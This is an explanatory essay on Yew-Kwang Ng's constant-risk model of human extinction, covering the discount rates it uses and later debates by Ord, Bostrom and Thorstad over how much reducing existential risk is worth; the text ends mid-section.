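# Yew-Kwang Ng's constant-risk model and the value of reducing extinction risk

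## Extinction risk as a discount on future welfare

Yew-Kwang Ng's constant-risk model is a way of valuing humanity's future when humanity has the same small chance of dying out each year. Ng used it to judge climate policy, and philosophers now use the same mathematics to ask how much good it does to reduce extinction risk. Extinction risk here means the probability that humanity dies out in a given period, if it has survived until then.

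In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng found that a rise in extinction risk can either increase or decrease our willingness to reduce it. Ng compares the situation to owning a house in bushfire country, where a greater threat of fire makes it less sensible to pay for interior decoration and seems to make it more sensible to clear the scrub around the walls. A larger extinction risk leaves more to remove, which is a reason to act. But if people remove only part of it, the rest may soon cut short the future they have saved, which makes that future less worth saving.

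Ng is a welfare economist who taught at Monash University in Australia and later at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He is also a utilitarian who holds that what ultimately matters is the unweighted sum of individual welfare, and he defines welfare as net happiness.

### Two discount rates

Discounting a future benefit means counting it for less than the same benefit today. Some economists discount future welfare simply because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, Ng (2010) rejects this for public decisions. He grants that an individual may be impatient or short-sighted, but argues that a society choosing on behalf of present and future people must treat their welfare impartially.

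Ng accepts one reason for discounting future welfare, which is that we may not survive to have it. Someone who maximises expected welfare multiplies the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability. Welfare 500 years from now therefore gets a weight equal to the chance that humanity lasts 500 years. This weight is lower because the people of that time are less certain to exist, though they matter as much as anyone. The yearly rate at which the weight falls is the uncertainty discount rate, written δ.

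The same δ appears in the Ramsey equation, which economists use to discount future consumption and which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, which equals the market interest rate in a simple economy, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. Marginal utility (the welfare from one more unit of consumption) falls by η% when consumption rises by 1%.

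The discount rate includes ηg because future people will probably be richer than we are. If consumption per head grows at 2% a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as we do. With η at 2, an extra dollar will then add about a fiftieth as much to their welfare as to ours. That is a good reason not to make sacrifices now to make them richer still, but it doesn't affect how much their happiness counts.

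The dispute over the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on the economics of climate change, centred on these numbers. The report called for strong and immediate action. Ng reports that Stern took δ as 0.1%, η as 1 and g as 2%, for a total of 2.1% a year. William Nordhaus preferred 5.5%, with δ at 1.5% and η at 2, and Martin Weitzman preferred 6%, with δ at 2% and η at 2. Ng sides with the critics on how to discount consumption. He reads happiness studies as suggesting that consumption beyond a comfortable level adds little to welfare, so η should be well above 1. An η of 3 gives a rate of 6% even with δ at zero. He settles on about 5% for the next couple of centuries. He does not expect 2% growth to last much longer than that, since 10,000 years of it would multiply output by 10<sup>86</sup>, a million times the number of atoms in the visible universe.

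At a discount rate of 5% a year, the distant future has almost no present value. Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, calculates that a payment of $10,000 every year for ever, starting 200 years from now, is worth $11.56 today. Welfare discounted at 0.01% a year keeps about 98% of its weight over the same 200 years. Extinction takes away all the welfare of everyone who would have lived, so the lower rate determines how much preventing it is worth.

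This last step involves an ethical commitment. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard discounting framework takes the size of the future population as given. Anyone who uses it to compare futures with different numbers of people is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. Extinction is the extreme case of such a difference in population. Ng accepts the sum as a matter of pure morality, though he thinks one can still argue for preventing catastrophes on the basis of average welfare instead.

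The rest of the argument does not use the interest rate. From here on, r is the extinction risk per century and v is the value of one century of human existence.

### Survival when the risk is constant

In a constant-risk model, the extinction risk is the same in every period. Ng assumes this for simplicity and accepts that the true rate may change over time. If the yearly risk is δ, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − δ, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − δ)<sup>t</sup>, which shrinks geometrically as t grows.

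The expected length of the future follows in a few lines. Let L be the number of years humanity can expect to have, counting the present one. The present year contributes 1. With probability 1 − δ humanity reaches next year, and because the risk has not changed, it then has exactly the same prospects as it has now, namely L more years. So

L = 1 + (1 − δ)L

and therefore L = 1/δ. A risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives 10,000. Measured in centuries, the expected length is 1/r. If one leaves out the current period and counts only those still to come, as some later writers do, the answer is one period shorter.

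Under constant risk, past survival does not lengthen this expectation, so a humanity that has already lasted a million years can still expect 1/δ more. The expected length is an average over very unequal outcomes. When δ is small, the chance of lasting at least 1/δ years is only about 37%.

Ng calculated the probability of survival at three yearly rates:

| Years from now | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% (Stern) | δ = 0.01% (Ng's upper limit) |
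|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.48% | 99.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.77% | 90.48% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.672% | 60.65% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.0045% | 36.79% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.0045% |

Stern's critics had complained that a δ of 0.1% was too low, but Ng replies that it is far too high as an estimate of annual extinction risk. It implies a chance of more than 9.5% that humanity dies out within a century, and a chance of less than one in 20,000 that it lasts 10,000 years. A δ of 1% makes extinction within a century nearly twice as likely as survival, yet Nordhaus and Weitzman used even higher values. Ng suspects that the highest values in the literature reflect a preference for discounting welfare itself, not a belief that extinction is near. One reviewer of his paper suggested separating the two by setting δ to zero and giving survival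 its own symbol. Ng thought this might be the better notation but did not adopt it.

### Why Ng puts the rate so low

Ng holds that δ should be at least ten times smaller than Stern's figure, so no more than 0.01% a year. As part of his case, he cites estimates by the palaeontologist David Raup that a vertebrate species lasts two to four million years on average. If the risk is constant, that average implies a yearly risk 200 to 400 times lower than 0.01%. Species that live in many places and eat many kinds of food, as humans do, tend to last longer than specialists. The averages also count a species as ended when it evolves into another one, which is not the kind of ending that concerns Ng.

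He also points out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about half a million years, by his dating, and has survived plagues and wars without coming near extinction. Bodies a kilometre or more across hit the Earth only about once in 500,000 years, and he expects us to learn to deflect them.

Only survivors can look back, so any observer would find a long history of survival, however dangerous the past had been. This is an obvious objection to reasoning from the record. Ng acknowledges in a footnote that our past survival "may have to be suitably qualified" because of this selection effect, but he thinks Bostrom overstates the point in saying that past success gives no ground for expecting future success.

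Later work mostly supports Ng on this. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used a constant-risk model to find which yearly extinction rates are compatible with 200,000 years of human survival. They concluded that the risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Ng's upper limit of 1 in 10,000, though low, is therefore too high as an estimate of natural risk.

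Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested for survivor bias. Suppose early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing writing, before anyone could study the species' past. If the extinction rate had been high, the few lineages that passed this step would have done so unusually early, so their histories up to that point would be short. Ours is long, so it is still evidence against a high rate. In their simplest model, the correction changes the upper bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. The argument fails if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years and cannot happen early, but they find that implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some luck.

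The record of human survival cannot bound the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced. Ng separates exogenous risk, such as a comet collision, which is largely beyond our control, from anthropogenic risk, which people cause and can reduce. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so 200,000 years without them are no evidence of how long we can live with them. Ng concedes that modern technology may have raised the danger. He still keeps δ low because he thinks we will very probably cope with the problems global warming creates, unless we insist on business as usual. This political judgement is the weakest part of his case for 0.01%, because it rests on a hope about how people will act rather than the evidence about nature that supports the rest of his case. It also matters a good deal for his policy conclusion that anthropogenic risk calls for strong action now.

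### Bostrom's and Ord's estimates

Philosophers who write on this subject usually discuss existential risk, Nick Bostrom's term for the risk of human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The constant-risk models count only extinction.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom made a claim that has shaped much of the later debate. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

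A "reduction" in risk can be relative or absolute. A relative reduction removes a fraction of the existing risk, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth leaves 18%. An absolute reduction removes a fixed number of percentage points. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that Bostrom's sum makes sense only for an absolute reduction in the total risk over the whole billion years. Reductions also differ in how long they last. A one-century reduction lowers the risk only in this century, while a permanent reduction lowers it in every later century too.

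Bostrom's figure depends heavily on those billion years. If the risk were constant at Ng's upper limit of 0.01% a year, the expected future would be 10,000 years long. A population of a billion would live 10<sup>13</sup> life-years in that time, a hundred-thousandth of the life-years in Bostrom's estimate.

Many who share Bostrom's view of the stakes also think the present danger is far greater than Ng allowed. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he puts existential risk this century at "about one in six". He thinks the natural risk cannot be much above 1 in 10,000 per century. He considers artificial intelligence that escapes human control the largest risk, at 1 in 10, followed by pandemics at 1 in 30, and climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice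 Revisited*, Ord said he thought the nuclear risk had gone up and the climate risk down, but that none of the four numbers had "moved that far".

A risk of one in six, spread evenly over a hundred years, comes to about 0.18% a year. That is nearly double the Stern rate, which Ng had called excessive, and eighteen times his own upper limit. The comparison is rough because Ord's figure includes catastrophes short of extinction and because he does not expect the risk to stay constant. If it did, and if every such catastrophe meant extinction, humanity could expect to last about six centuries.

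In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad calls the two beliefs the astronomical value thesis and existential risk pessimism. The astronomical value thesis is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, and he uses a figure of 20%. Thorstad argues that pessimism undermines the astronomical value thesis, though people often take it as support.

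## What Ng argued about reducing extinction risk

Ng used this arithmetic decades before Thorstad used it to argue against the astronomical value thesis, and he drew a different practical conclusion. He wanted the world to spend heavily on preventing extinction, and he first had to decide whether that spending should have a limit.

### Very cautious, but not extremely cautious

In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious...?*, Ng (1991) considers projects such as nuclear power stations, which bring a certain gain but may carry a small risk of destroying us. He calls a society extremely cautious if it refuses every project that might lower its chance of survival. Extreme caution would be rational if the future held infinite expected welfare, because losing even a tiny fraction of that welfare would be an infinite loss.

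An infinite future would also prevent people from favouring themselves when survival is at stake. Suppose the present generation will give up one unit of its own welfare only if the future gains at least N units. An infinite loss divided by N is still infinite, so this generation would have to treat extinction risks as if it were perfectly impartial. It could try to treat the risk itself differently, for example by accepting a 0.1% chance of destroying the future in return for x units of welfare now. Ng replies that this conflicts with its other choices, because it gives up infinite expected welfare for a finite gain. Both this generation and its descendants would be better off if it took fewer such risks and made fewer ordinary sacrifices in exchange.

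If total welfare is now W a year and grows at a yearly rate i, and the yearly extinction risk is δ, then expected welfare summed over all future time is W/(δ − i) when δ is larger than i, and infinite otherwise. Ng put δ at about 0.01%, while world population alone was growing by more than 1% a year, so on those figures the sum is infinite.

A population can't keep growing by 1% a year forever, because people are made of matter. After 20,000 years it would be more than 10<sup>86</sup> times larger. Their bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light years, which is as far as anyone could have travelled by then. Slower growth only postpones the problem, because doubling the time multiplies the reachable matter by about eight, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that. Happiness per person is also limited, because a brain can enjoy only so much. Ng allows that genetic engineering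 might raise this limit a trillionfold, but he expects that still greater capacities for happiness would need bigger brains, and so more matter.

Ng concludes that expected welfare is enormous but finite, so we should be very cautious without being extremely cautious. In his 2018 lecture, he used the same point against Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which implies that we should be willing to give up all current consumption to avoid a future catastrophe. If the total is finite, no marginal gain can be infinitely valuable. In the interview *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he said that we should spend a lot of our money on environmental protection, but maybe not even most of it.

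In 1991, Ng explained why the formula assumes a constant δ. He found no strong enough reason to believe that humanity would be especially vulnerable for the next thousand years or so and fairly safe afterwards, or that it would be safe until the sun runs out. He reasoned that nuclear war threatens us now, but something much more destructive may threaten us in a thousand years. Since we know so little, he thought a constant rate was the more appropriate expectation, and it also made the mathematics much easier.

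### Trading consumption for survival

Economists who study climate policy usually compare the marginal utility of consumption today with the marginal utility of consumption later. In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* (online 2010, print 2011), Ng argued that this comparison misses the main issue when extinction is possible. We would still give up only some consumption, but we would save future people's entire lives, so we have to compare marginal utility today with total utility later.

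That requires a cardinal scale of welfare, which measures how much better one state is than another, and many economists distrust such scales. Ng suggests three sources of evidence: what people actually pay to lower their own risk of death, what they say they would pay, and a utility function that fits the findings of happiness studies. He considers none of them reliable alone. Even actual payments may be misleading, because evolution has probably made us fear death more than is good for our welfare.

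Ng thinks happiness studies suggest that total utility is high and the marginal utility of consumption is low. Average happiness is 7 or more out of 10 even in many poor countries. Because extra consumption adds little, Ng had agreed with Stern's critics that we should not sacrifice much to make our descendants richer. For the same reason, he thinks we should sacrifice a lot when it affects whether those descendants will exist.

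Ng illustrates the difference with a simulation of three policies. The first is business as usual. The second cuts emissions, which slows growth in this century and speeds it up in the next, but leaves extinction risk unchanged. The third cuts emissions further and lowers the risk from the second century on. Basic utility per head is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it starts at 0 and never reaches 1. Ng also assumes that population growth and better technology raise total welfare by 1% a year in the first century, 0.1% in the second and 0.01% after that.

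| | Business as usual | Emission cuts, risk unchanged | Stronger cuts, lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, years 0–100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, years 100–200 | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 0–100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Yearly extinction risk, years 100–200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Yearly extinction risk after year 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
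| Expected utility, years 0–100 | 107.88 | 92.50 | 88.80 |
| Expected utility, years 100–200 | 94.77 | 91.80 | 91.43 |
| Expected utility after year 200 | 3,208.87 | 3,211.33 | 4,834.04 |
| Total | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

If emission cuts affect only consumption, business as usual is slightly better. If the cuts also lower extinction risk, they reduce utility over the next 200 years by about 22 units and increase it after that by about 1,625 units.

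Almost all of this gain of 1,625 units comes from the permanent fall in yearly risk from 0.04% to 0.03%. None of it comes from a better chance of surviving the first 200 years, because the sum for the years after 200, as printed in Ng's appendix, starts with a weight of 1, as though humanity were certain to survive until then. The sum also leaves out the welfare growth of the first two centuries. Restoring both factors doesn't change the ranking of the three policies. After subtracting welfare growth of 0.01% a year, the net discount rates are 0.03% and 0.02%. One unit of utility a year for ever is worth 3,333 units at the first rate and 5,000 at the second. If the cuts had lowered the risk only between years 100 and 200, the value of everything after year 200 would have risen by about 1%.

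Ng offers the simulation only as an illustration, and the result depends on the risks he chose. He assumes that emission cuts lower extinction risk permanently, and he does not estimate the actual reduction. The 0.04% risk under business as usual is four times his own upper limit for δ. On the other hand, a starting utility of 0 treats life today as neither good nor bad, and Ng takes the happiness studies to show a level well above that. A higher starting utility would make survival worth more.

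### The house fire and the two sources of risk

Ng objected in 2011 that analysts of climate policy had treated δ as given, when it depends partly on what we do. One of his reviewers had noticed that if δ is held fixed, low-lying island states, which rising seas may flood, would have a higher discount rate and so would make less effort to limit climate change. Ng agreed that this is counterintuitive and explained that the calculation leaves out the effect of that effort on δ.

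Ng makes the same point by comparison with a house in bushfire country, where clearing the scrub lowers the danger of fire but decorating the interior does not.

Ng applied this to his distinction between exogenous and anthropogenic risk. A higher risk of celestial collision makes every future benefit less certain, so it weakens the case for sacrificing consumption now. But he wrote in 2011 that a higher risk from global warming "should increase our willingness" to make sacrifices, because they can reduce that risk.

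He later revised the second claim. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, he wrote that a greater risk can, unexpectedly, also make us less willing to reduce it, and he gave precise conditions for each outcome. A higher anthropogenic risk also makes the future benefits less certain, so in the 2018 lecture Ng said only that it "may" make us more willing to act.

### When a greater danger makes a cut less valuable

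A simple calculation shows how both outcomes can occur. It is an illustration and not Ng's own derivation. Let the yearly extinction risk be e + a, where e is exogenous and a is anthropogenic, and suppose a policy permanently removes a fraction k of the anthropogenic part. Since the expected future is one divided by the yearly risk, the policy adds this many years:

1/(e + (1 − k)a) − 1/(e + a) = ka / [(e + a)(e + (1 − k)a)]

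The table takes e as 0.01% and supposes that the policy halves the anthropogenic risk, so k is 50%.

| Anthropogenic risk per year (a) | Expected years without the policy | Expected years with the policy | Gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 9,091 | 9,524 | 433 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 6,667 | 1,667 |
| 0.04% | 2,000 | 3,333 | 1,333 |
| 0.1% | 909 | 1,667 | 758 |

The numerator, ka, is the risk the policy removes, and it grows in proportion to a. The denominator is the total risk before the policy multiplied by the total risk after it. While a is small compared with e, the denominator hardly changes, so a greater danger makes the policy more valuable. Once a is large, the denominator grows roughly with the square of a, so the gain shrinks. The gain peaks when a equals e/√(1 − k), which is about 0.014% in this example.

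If the policy removes all the anthropogenic risk (k = 1), the gain always rises with that risk, a. The house-fire analogy works in this case because clearing the scrub removes all the risk it posed to the house. If there is no exogenous risk, the gain from removing any fixed fraction k less than 1 always falls as a rises. A higher exogenous risk always lowers the gain, as Ng said in 2011.

Ord attributes nearly all existential risk to human causes, and his estimates are far above the turning point for a policy that halves human-caused risk. If the risk were constant and every existential catastrophe meant extinction, a higher estimate would make the policy less valuable. The gain can still be very large, though. At a human-caused risk of 0.04%, the policy adds fewer years than at 0.01%, but it still lengthens the expected future by two-thirds.

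### Ng's case for strong action

In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng supports immediate and strong measures to protect the environment, including cuts in greenhouse gases, and concludes that they are compatible with a consumption discount rate of about 5%. He does not argue that reducing extinction risk has only modest value. In the 2018 lecture, he summarised his analysis by saying that the benefits are many thousand times the costs under very wide ranges of assumptions, compared with about 70 times in the 2011 simulation.

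Ng called imminent extinction from climate change very unlikely even under business as usual, but thought it might follow from changes that reinforce one another. Melting sea ice, for example, exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight, and warmer oceans may release methane from under the sea floor. He argued that even a very small probability of extinction from such causes is unacceptable. He told Wiblin and Harris he would change his flight if there were a 1% chance of a time bomb on board.

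The cost Ng had in mind was slightly slower growth. If income per head grows at 1.5% a year, people 300 years from now will have 87 times our income. If heavy investment in environmental protection lowers growth to 1.4%, they will have nearly 65 times our income, and Ng thought they would plainly prefer that to a serious chance of never being born. He proposed taxing pollution at no less than the marginal cost of reducing it. We can estimate that cost from what we already spend on reducing pollution, but the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is harder to estimate because it may come centuries later. He calculated that the revenue would more than pay for the best level of spending on reducing pollution.

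Ng also named nuclear war and artificial superintelligence as worrying human-caused risks. He gave climate change priority over AI partly because protecting the environment does good even if extinction was never likely. In 2018, he feared that alarm about AI might lead to premature regulation and delay large benefits.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) list Ng's 2016 paper with studies of asteroids and pandemics that use what they call the long-run argument for giving extinction special priority. This argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between them is greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe, because extinction also prevents every later generation.

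Alexandrie and Eden object that this assumes population would eventually recover from any smaller disaster. They examine three models of how many children people have, and only one clearly supports the assumption. In a model where social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity may leave every later generation half as large as it would have been. Preventing such a disaster could then be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. Ng's 2011 simulation did not include disasters that kill millions without causing extinction, but he noted that including them might make strong emission cuts worthwhile even for the people of the next two centuries.

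## The value of reducing risk for one century when risk stays constant

Almost all of the gain in Ng's simulation came from a fall in extinction risk that lasted for ever. Few measures are likely to last that long, since treaties can lapse and later generations can neglect the defences they inherit. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a reduction in risk that lasts one century. He values it with a formula from Ord, which he calls the Simple Model.

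### The Simple Model

This is a constant-risk model in which every century has the same value, v, and nothing of value comes after an existential catastrophe.

A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it. The chance of that is 1 − r for this century, (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> for the next and so on, so the expected value of the future, V, is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

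At Thorstad's pessimistic 20%, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

If humanity gets through this century, it has had a century worth v, and it has a future worth V ahead of it, because the odds are the same as they were at the start. Together these come to v + V, which equals v/r. Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. The gain is this extra chance multiplied by what survival is worth:

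fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence. Ord, quoted in Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), explains that when the risk is high there is not much future to save, when it is low we cannot make a large difference to whether that future happens, and "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

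The gain can never be more than v, because f can never be more than 1. If humanity were perfectly safe for the next hundred years, people at the end of that time would face the same odds we face today and could expect a future of the same length, so the only gain would be one safe century.

If the reduction is instead absolute, so that the risk falls by f percentage points, the chance of survival rises by f and the gain is fv/r. This gain is smaller when the risk is higher, because the expected future after surviving is shorter.

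| Risk per century (r) | Value of the future | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | Removing 0.1 percentage points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 0.1v | 0.5v |

Which column matters depends on what a given effort can achieve. Sittler follows Ord in thinking that a percentage point of risk is much harder to remove when few are left, which makes relative reduction the more natural measure. This is a plausible guess about the effort required, but it does not follow from the mathematics. Pessimism makes a given effort more valuable only if the effort removes a larger fraction of the risk when the risk is high. Thorstad allows in a footnote that risk may be easier to reduce when there is more of it.

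### One century or for ever

With Ng's yearly rates, the gain from reducing risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. At a risk of 0.04% a year, humanity can expect 2,500 more years. Permanently lowering the risk to 0.03% raises this to 3,333 years, a gain of about 833. If the risk returns to 0.04% after a century, the gain is only about 25 years. The formula fv gives the same answer, because the reduction removes a quarter of the risk for one century and a quarter of a century is 25 years.

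A permanent relative reduction is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r

and this has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as f approaches 1. It can still be small if the risk is high. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of a 10% cut in the risk of every century at once. If the risk is 20%, the cut is worth five-ninths of v. Even a 90% cut in every century is worth only 45v.

In these examples, the risk falls by a fixed fraction. If it falls to a fixed level instead, the starting risk hardly changes the value of the reduction, as Harris notes in *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Cutting the risk to 0.1% for ever is worth 995v from a start of 20% and 950v from a start of 2%. But the pessimist who starts from 20% has to divide the risk by 200, while someone who starts from 2% has to divide it by 20.

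A permanent reduction also depends on people who do not exist yet. In Thorstad's example, if our own generation runs a risk of one in ten, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. We can't monitor or punish those generations, and each would bear only a small part of the loss if humanity died out.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

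Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. But his example is a reduction of 10<sup>−8</sup> in what Thorstad calls cumulative risk, the total risk over a billion years. Thorstad objects that readers will easily mistake this for a small reduction in the risk we face now.

If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. For humanity to have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of lasting a billion years (ten million centuries), the risk in each century must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's figure is 1.6), roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. So for a pessimist who expects constant risk, Bostrom's apparently tiny change would require an enormous reduction in risk in every century for a billion years.

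In the Simple Model, subtracting the same 10<sup>−8</sup> from this century's risk alone gains 10<sup>−8</sup> × v/r. On Bostrom's assumptions, v is a billion lives, so the gain is 50 lives if the risk is 20% a century and 1,000 lives if it is 1%, which is roughly Ng's upper limit. The gain would reach a hundred million lives only if humanity faced no risk at all after this century for the rest of the billion years.

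Thorstad grants that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false. The arithmetic is correct for cumulative risk, and the dispute is over whether anyone alive today can change cumulative risk by that much.

### Adding risks we cannot control

Ng's distinction between exogenous and anthropogenic risk changes the one-century result slightly. Let e be the exogenous risk and a the anthropogenic risk, both now measured per century, and suppose that a policy removes a fraction k of the anthropogenic part for this century only. The chance of survival rises by ka, and survival is worth v/(e + a), so the gain is

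kv × a/(e + a)

With e at 1% and k at 50%, the policy is worth 0.05v when the anthropogenic risk is 0.1%, 0.25v when it is 1% and 0.45v when it is 10%. This gain keeps rising with the anthropogenic risk, whereas the gain from a permanent policy peaks and then falls. The one-century gain never exceeds kv, which here is half the value of a century, and a higher exogenous risk still lowers it.

### If future centuries are worth more than ours

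The assumption that every century has the same value is hard to believe, because future centuries may have more people, who live longer and better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests the result by letting value grow. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth.

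As before, the gain is the extra chance of survival, fr, multiplied by the value of survival. With linear growth, survival is worth v/r<sup>2</sup> instead of v/r, so the gain becomes fv/r. With quadratic growth, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup>. The table shows the value of a 10% relative reduction.

| | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value, this century only | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
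| Constant value, every century | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |
| Linear growth, this century only | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth, this century only | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth, this century only | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

If each century is more valuable than the last, the value of reducing risk is no longer capped at one century, and it can be very large when risk is low. Growth adds much less for a pessimist, who thinks risk is high. At a risk of 20%, even quadratic growth makes the reduction worth less than five present centuries. The faster value grows, the more of it lies in the distant future, which humanity is less likely to reach when risk is high.

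Exponential growth is a bigger problem for Thorstad's argument. If value grows by at least r/(1 − r) per century, the expected value of the future is infinite. At a risk of 20%, growth of 25% a century, or about 0.2% a year, is enough. Sittler notes that world population alone more than tripled over the last century. Thorstad replies, much as Ng did in 1991, that such growth cannot continue forever, and adds that people who become a million times richer do not become a million times better off.

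A critic can accept all this and still object that the value of a century might jump. If humanity settles other stars or learns to make people far happier, a typical future century could be worth a million of ours, even if growth then stops. Ng expects brain stimulation and genetic engineering to raise welfare enormously if we survive the next century or two, though he warns that such technologies may bring new extinction risks.

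In a variation on the Simple Model, the risk stays at 20% per century, but every century after the first n is a million times more valuable. If the jump comes after one century, a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth about 80,000v. If it comes after ten centuries, the reduction is worth about 10,700v, and after fifty centuries only about 1.5v, because humanity will almost certainly have died out before then.

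Thorstad's reply is partly about this timing. In his appendix on cubic growth, he says that expansion into space needs to begin soon to help the case for reducing risk, and he doubts that it will be fast. He examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts to spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light after a thousand years. Tarsney found that spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the yearly extinction risk is below about 0.0135%. When Thorstad slows the expansion by giving each colony a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the risk must be below about 0.00145% a year. Ng's upper limit of 0.01% falls between these two thresholds.

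The other part of the reply is that future centuries may be worth less than ours. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have 1.66 children on average, so births dwindle and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even with no extinction risk.

This reply succeeds against growth that is slow or starts late, but it is weaker against an early jump. Today's birth rates are little evidence of what people will be able or willing to do in five hundred years, and Thorstad says that such projections may be wrong. Someone who expects an early jump of a millionfold can believe that the risk will stay at 20% and still assign a very high value to reducing it. They would have to be very optimistic about the value of the next few centuries and very pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving them.

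### How much a modest value is

Without such a jump, Thorstad calls the value of a one-century reduction modest, meaning modest compared with the astronomical estimates. A measure that removes 1% of this century's risk is still worth a hundredth of v, or the welfare of everyone on Earth for a year, and few public projects do as much good.

A century in which ten billion people are alive contains 10<sup>12</sup> years of life, so lowering this century's risk by one part in a trillion is worth one year of one person's life. Thorstad observes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that. If the astronomical value thesis were true, even a reduction this small could outweigh nearly anything else we might do.

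Thorstad estimates the difference in dollars by reworking a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that the population would stay at ten billion for the next million years barring catastrophe. On their highest estimate of that risk, 2% a century, saving a year of life costs about 12 cents. Thorstad includes all other dangers and sets the total risk at 20% a century. The cost of saving a year of life then rises to $50 if the reduction is permanent and $250 if it lasts one century.

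He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so the one-century reduction does less good per dollar than they do. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the reduction is still a bargain by their standards. But with the lower estimates of biological risk in the same study, it costs from about $35,000 to more than $3 million per year of life, which even a government might refuse to pay.

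### Who found the result first

Ord had the central result well before Thorstad wrote about it. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord describes a simple and natural model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asks what further assumptions would make it vast. Sittler's 2018 manuscript starts from Ord's unpublished work and derives the cap of one century's value. Thorstad cites a manuscript with the same title as Sittler's under the name Thomas Adamczewski.

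Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the model to Ord and Adamczewski. He extended it and used it to argue against combining pessimism with the astronomical value thesis. By his account, Ord and Adamczewski had considered only linear growth, and he added faster growth.

Ng is not in the reference lists of that paper, *Three mistakes* or *High risk, low reward*, but he has a fair claim to part of the argument. His paper *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* reported, six years before Thorstad's working paper, that a higher extinction risk can make us less willing to reduce it. The cap of one century comes from Ord, and it does not apply to Ng's 2011 simulation, which concerned a lasting reduction in risk.

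### A similar paradox in economics

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom* by studying why people are impatient. In their model, each person faces a constant risk m of dying while humanity survives and a constant risk M of dying in human extinction. A selfish person discounts future consumption at a rate of roughly m + M and has no reason to care which of the two risks is higher.

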